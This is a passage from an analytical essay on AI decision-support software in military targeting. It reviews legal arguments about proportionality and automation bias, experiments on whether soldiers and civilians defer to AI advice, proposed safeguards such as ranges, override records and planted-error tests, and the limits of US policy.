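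In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) warns that AI could increase total civilian harm even if every strike is lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or process them all. In his example, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would identify 18,250 a year. If each strike were expected to injure two civilians, the expected number of injuries per year would rise from 200 to 36,500 without any single strike becoming harder to justify.

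Shereshevsky, an Israeli law lecturer who developed this argument with Yuval Shany, presents it as theory. He leaves open whether armies deeply hostile to each other would cause much less destruction without the software. But the argument raises the possibility that nobody ever decided that 36,500 casualties were acceptable, which a review of individual strikes would miss.

### Dorsey's argument about quantification

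Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, makes the fullest case that software displaces judgment. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey 2025) starts from the premise that proportionality requires legal and ethical reasoning about a particular situation, which a formula cannot provide. Armies have nevertheless spent decades turning parts of it into numbers, such as blast radii, casualty estimates and cut-off values, and decision-support software now does this faster and on a larger scale. Dorsey worries that commanders will come to treat the computation as the assessment itself, and that their decisions may then look justified by an algorithm even when they break the law.

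Dorsey's later article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, describes several ways this could happen. A commander may anchor on the first casualty figure and adjust too little when new information arrives. Staff may trust a recommendation without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Officers who seldom make these assessments themselves may lose the skill. Dorsey also argues that labelling a number acceptable distracts people from the duty of precaution, because they ask whether the harm is below the limit when they should still be asking how to avoid it.

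The simulation of cyberattack planning by Maathuis and Cools illustrates her point. They suggest that a future version could let commanders test which policies "sustain a positive proportionality score" in a wider range of conditions. A commander who used it that way would be looking for conditions in which the attack scores well, but the legal question is whether this attack would cause excessive harm in the present circumstances.

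Dorsey accepts that the software can help to prevent violations of the law and protect civilians. She also cites Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl, who write on the ICRC's blog that the software can provide valuable input, including collateral damage estimates, to decisions the law requires, but should never replace human judgment.

Some of her article rests on the claim that AI systems cannot interpret ambiguity or reason about context as people do, and that claim is getting steadily weaker as AI improves. The argument about anchoring and automation bias, which researchers can test, would still hold even if the software were much better, because it concerns the people who use it.

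### Experiments on deference

Five experiments with soldiers, cadets or simulated lethal force give conflicting answers. They measured different things, and the conflict is smaller than it looks.

#### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) comes closest to a real strike decision. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, they found strong evidence that participants distrusted automated advice (algorithm aversion), especially when collateral damage was high.

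Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. More detailed information removed the difference. He does not give the size of these effects, and cautions that this is a single study.

The result counts against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. It is weaker evidence about whether they notice mistakes, because someone can approve fewer of a machine's recommendations overall and still fail to spot the wrong ones. Explanations also raised willingness to approve relative to human advice, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound.

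#### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point an aircraft identification task. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly, then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from a nine-country survey, first reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

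In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and members of the public 9.0 percent. These rates include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, as estimated by a statistical model that adjusted for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates distrust. It is based on 516 cadet trials, nearly all the easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include cases in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

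The cadets did pay attention to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. This is encouraging, provided that armies give their officers accurate information about testing.

#### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Participants saw eight images in succession for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. They then had to recall the symbol on one of the images. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

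In the first experiment (135 participants), people reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in these cases fell from 72 to 54 percent. In the second (423 participants), they reversed it in 67 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. They were less likely to change their answer if they had first identified civilians, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

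The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures. But like people reviewing a casualty estimate, the participants had no way to check the answer for themselves.

#### Australian trainee officers

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found almost the opposite. They showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels imitating AI object recognition, and some of these labels were wrong.

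Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. What the person was carrying mattered much more in most versions of the task. The instructions had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and participants could see the person themselves. With 81 participants, some estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

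#### Advice about whose lives to risk

Only one of the experiments asked people to weigh lives against each other. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war, from sacrificing every soldier to sacrificing every civilian.

After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48 percent of the cadets changed their answers, an effect size researchers usually call large (r = 0.58). Whether the adviser was a robot or a human made almost no difference. When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than they had been at the start.

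The dilemma involved millions of deaths, and no group answered it repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected them to. But the study suggests that views about acceptable harm can shift easily in either direction, and that a human adviser can shift them as much as a machine can.

| Study | Participants | Result | Main difference from a real strike decision |
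|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Less willing to approve strikes on AI advice | Simulated, but with a replica of a real system |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | About 8 and 18 percent followed wrong AI advice | Aircraft identification, with no strike |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 civilians | 58 and 67 percent reversed their answer | A memory task with random advice |
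| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | No significant effect | Participants saw the threat directly |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | 48 percent changed a moral choice | An imaginary war with millions of deaths |

The best explanation for the pattern may be that people defer less when they have good evidence of their own. The Australian trainees could see a rifle or a camera and mostly ignored the labels. Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory to go on and followed the robot. A commander reading a casualty estimate is usually closer to Holbrook's participants, since nobody can tell how many people are under a roof by looking at it.

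Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research outside the military which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. This tendency is a problem when a casualty estimate is nearly right in most strikes and disastrously wrong in a few, as at Hawija.

A direct test of Dorsey's concern would show officers the same strike with different casualty estimates, some of them wrong, and measure how much their judgment of what is excessive changed with the estimate. These five experiments mostly vary who gives the advice or whether it identifies a target correctly. Attitude surveys don't test the concern directly either. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examines what shapes trust in AI among officers at two US war colleges, but officers who express little trust in AI may still defer to it under pressure.

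### Why better predictions could help

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Dorsey in *Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article in the journal International Security. They treat AI as a way to make prediction cheaper. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as roads did when cars became cheap. Prediction is useful only with data and judgment, and they define judgment as deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Cheaper prediction should therefore make human judgment more important in war.

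They would automate a task fully only if the data are good and the aim is clear. If the data are good but the judgment is difficult, they would have people and machines work together. If the aim is clear but the data are poor, they warn of premature automation, in which a machine does the wrong thing with high confidence.

Most of the collateral damage estimate can be sorted this way. Looking up a radius is a good candidate for full automation. Predicting how many people are in a house during a war might be automated too early, because the aim is clear but the data are often bad. A person is needed to decide whether the harm is excessive, even when the data are perfect.

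This view is compatible with much of Dorsey's. Judgment can become more important while armies devote less time and fewer people to it, as the cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection staff suggest. The line between prediction and judgment is also less clear than the theory implies. In the example of the house, choosing to display the median instead of the 90th percentile is part of the prediction, but it involves a judgment about how much a small chance of ten casualties matters.

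The practical case for automation is that trusting an accurate estimate can save lives. Suppose an officer would have guessed 2 casualties and the software correctly predicts 12. Civilians are better off if the officer believes the software. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification.

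David Deptula, the retired Air Force general who criticised a casualty limit of zero, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI tools for reducing civilian casualties are "very, very useful". He added that policy restrictions had constrained decisions in Afghanistan more than any lack of intelligence or technology. If he is right, better software would do little to change the judgments he objected to, because policymakers made them.

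#### Limits chosen in advance

Some critics of targeting software want more numerical limits. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest presuming that a strike planned with such software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Alternatively, the law could allow these strikes only against high-value targets.

This would openly move part of the judgment from the commander to states, which would choose the threshold. Anyone could dispute that threshold. A strike below it would still need its own proportionality assessment, which makes the rule safer than a cut-off value that officers read as permission.

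Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would have trouble defining a high-value target, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. The rule would also depend on the accuracy of the estimate. If the software displays 0 for a house where ten people are sheltering, the strike passes even a strict threshold.

### What a reviewer could demand

Someone reviewing a system of this kind could ask for several safeguards. Each would expose a different weakness, and none would be enough alone.

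#### A range and a list of exclusions

For the house in the example, the screen could show "0 to 10, most likely 0" instead of a single number. The commander would then at least know that ten casualties were possible. The approval rule would also have to specify which end of the range to compare with the cut-off. If officers compare only the most likely number, showing the range won't change the result of that comparison.

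A range covers only the uncertainties that someone has put into the model. At Hawija, the software could have shown a narrow range around zero because the method excluded secondary explosions. The display therefore also needs to show what the estimate leaves out, next to the result and in terms specific to the strike, such as "Explosives reported on site, secondary explosion not assessed." Users would soon stop noticing a standard warning that appeared on every estimate.

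#### A separate written reason

Before seeing the casualty estimate, the commander could write down the expected military advantage and the most civilian harm it would justify. Suppose the commander writes "4 casualties" for the command post and then sees an estimate of 7 for the day attack. The commander can reject that attack or raise the limit, but has to write down the reason for any increase so that a reviewer can read it.

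Holbrook's results suggest that people can still be influenced after committing to an answer, since participants had already chosen before the robot disagreed. The main benefit of committing first is that it leaves a record of any change of mind. If the records show that commanders regularly raise their limits to meet the estimate, a reviewer would have evidence of the anchoring that Dorsey fears.

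To study such systems, Devitt proposes a set of questions that ask operators how responsible they feel for a decision. If operators answer that the software really made the decision, they have identified a problem before an investigator has to find it.

#### Records of overrides and planted errors

*AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that military units appoint officers to document flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users, much as the armed services already report accidents. These records should include each time someone rejected or changed the software's output, and why.

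A low rate of overrides is hard to interpret. If staff change 2 of 200 estimates, the software may be excellent or the staff may be barely checking them. Planting errors in a training exercise could help tell which. If instructors insert 20 wrong estimates and the staff catch 5, three-quarters of such errors would get through, at least in training.

#### Tests against outcomes

Comparing estimates with the results of strikes can also test the safeguards. If the software gives ranges that should contain the true number of casualties 90 percent of the time, investigators can count how often they do. This comparison would require measuring the same kinds of harm before and after a strike, as *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* recommends.

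Reviewers should also compare strikes for which the program tried many plans with those for which it tried few. If actual harm exceeds the estimate by more when the program tried many plans, the search is probably selecting underestimates. These checks require the force to keep the inputs, the rejected plans and the exact version of the software. Otherwise, after an update, nobody can reproduce the estimate the commander saw.

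### What US policy requires

The main US policy on human judgment and autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. Kahn and colleagues still cited that version in May 2026. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

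These requirements would be useful for estimation software, but the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It generally does not cover a program that recommends a target or estimates casualties and leaves the attack to people. It would apply if the same software were part of a weapon that selected and engaged targets. A casualty estimate could therefore strongly influence a strike but be subject to fewer specific rules than the weapon that carries it out.

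Broader commitments do cover decision-support software. Under the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, personnel should exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for how they use AI. In 2023 the United States led a political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither text requires ranges, lists of exclusions, records of overrides or a written reason for each strike.

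The law of war still requires a commander to judge proportionality, whatever software the staff use. The House committee's bill would close part of the gap by extending the Pentagon's AI policy to target development and weaponeering. Its effect would depend on the details, because US officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term that sets no fixed level of human judgment. The term alone does not determine how long a commander must spend on a strike or what the screen must show.
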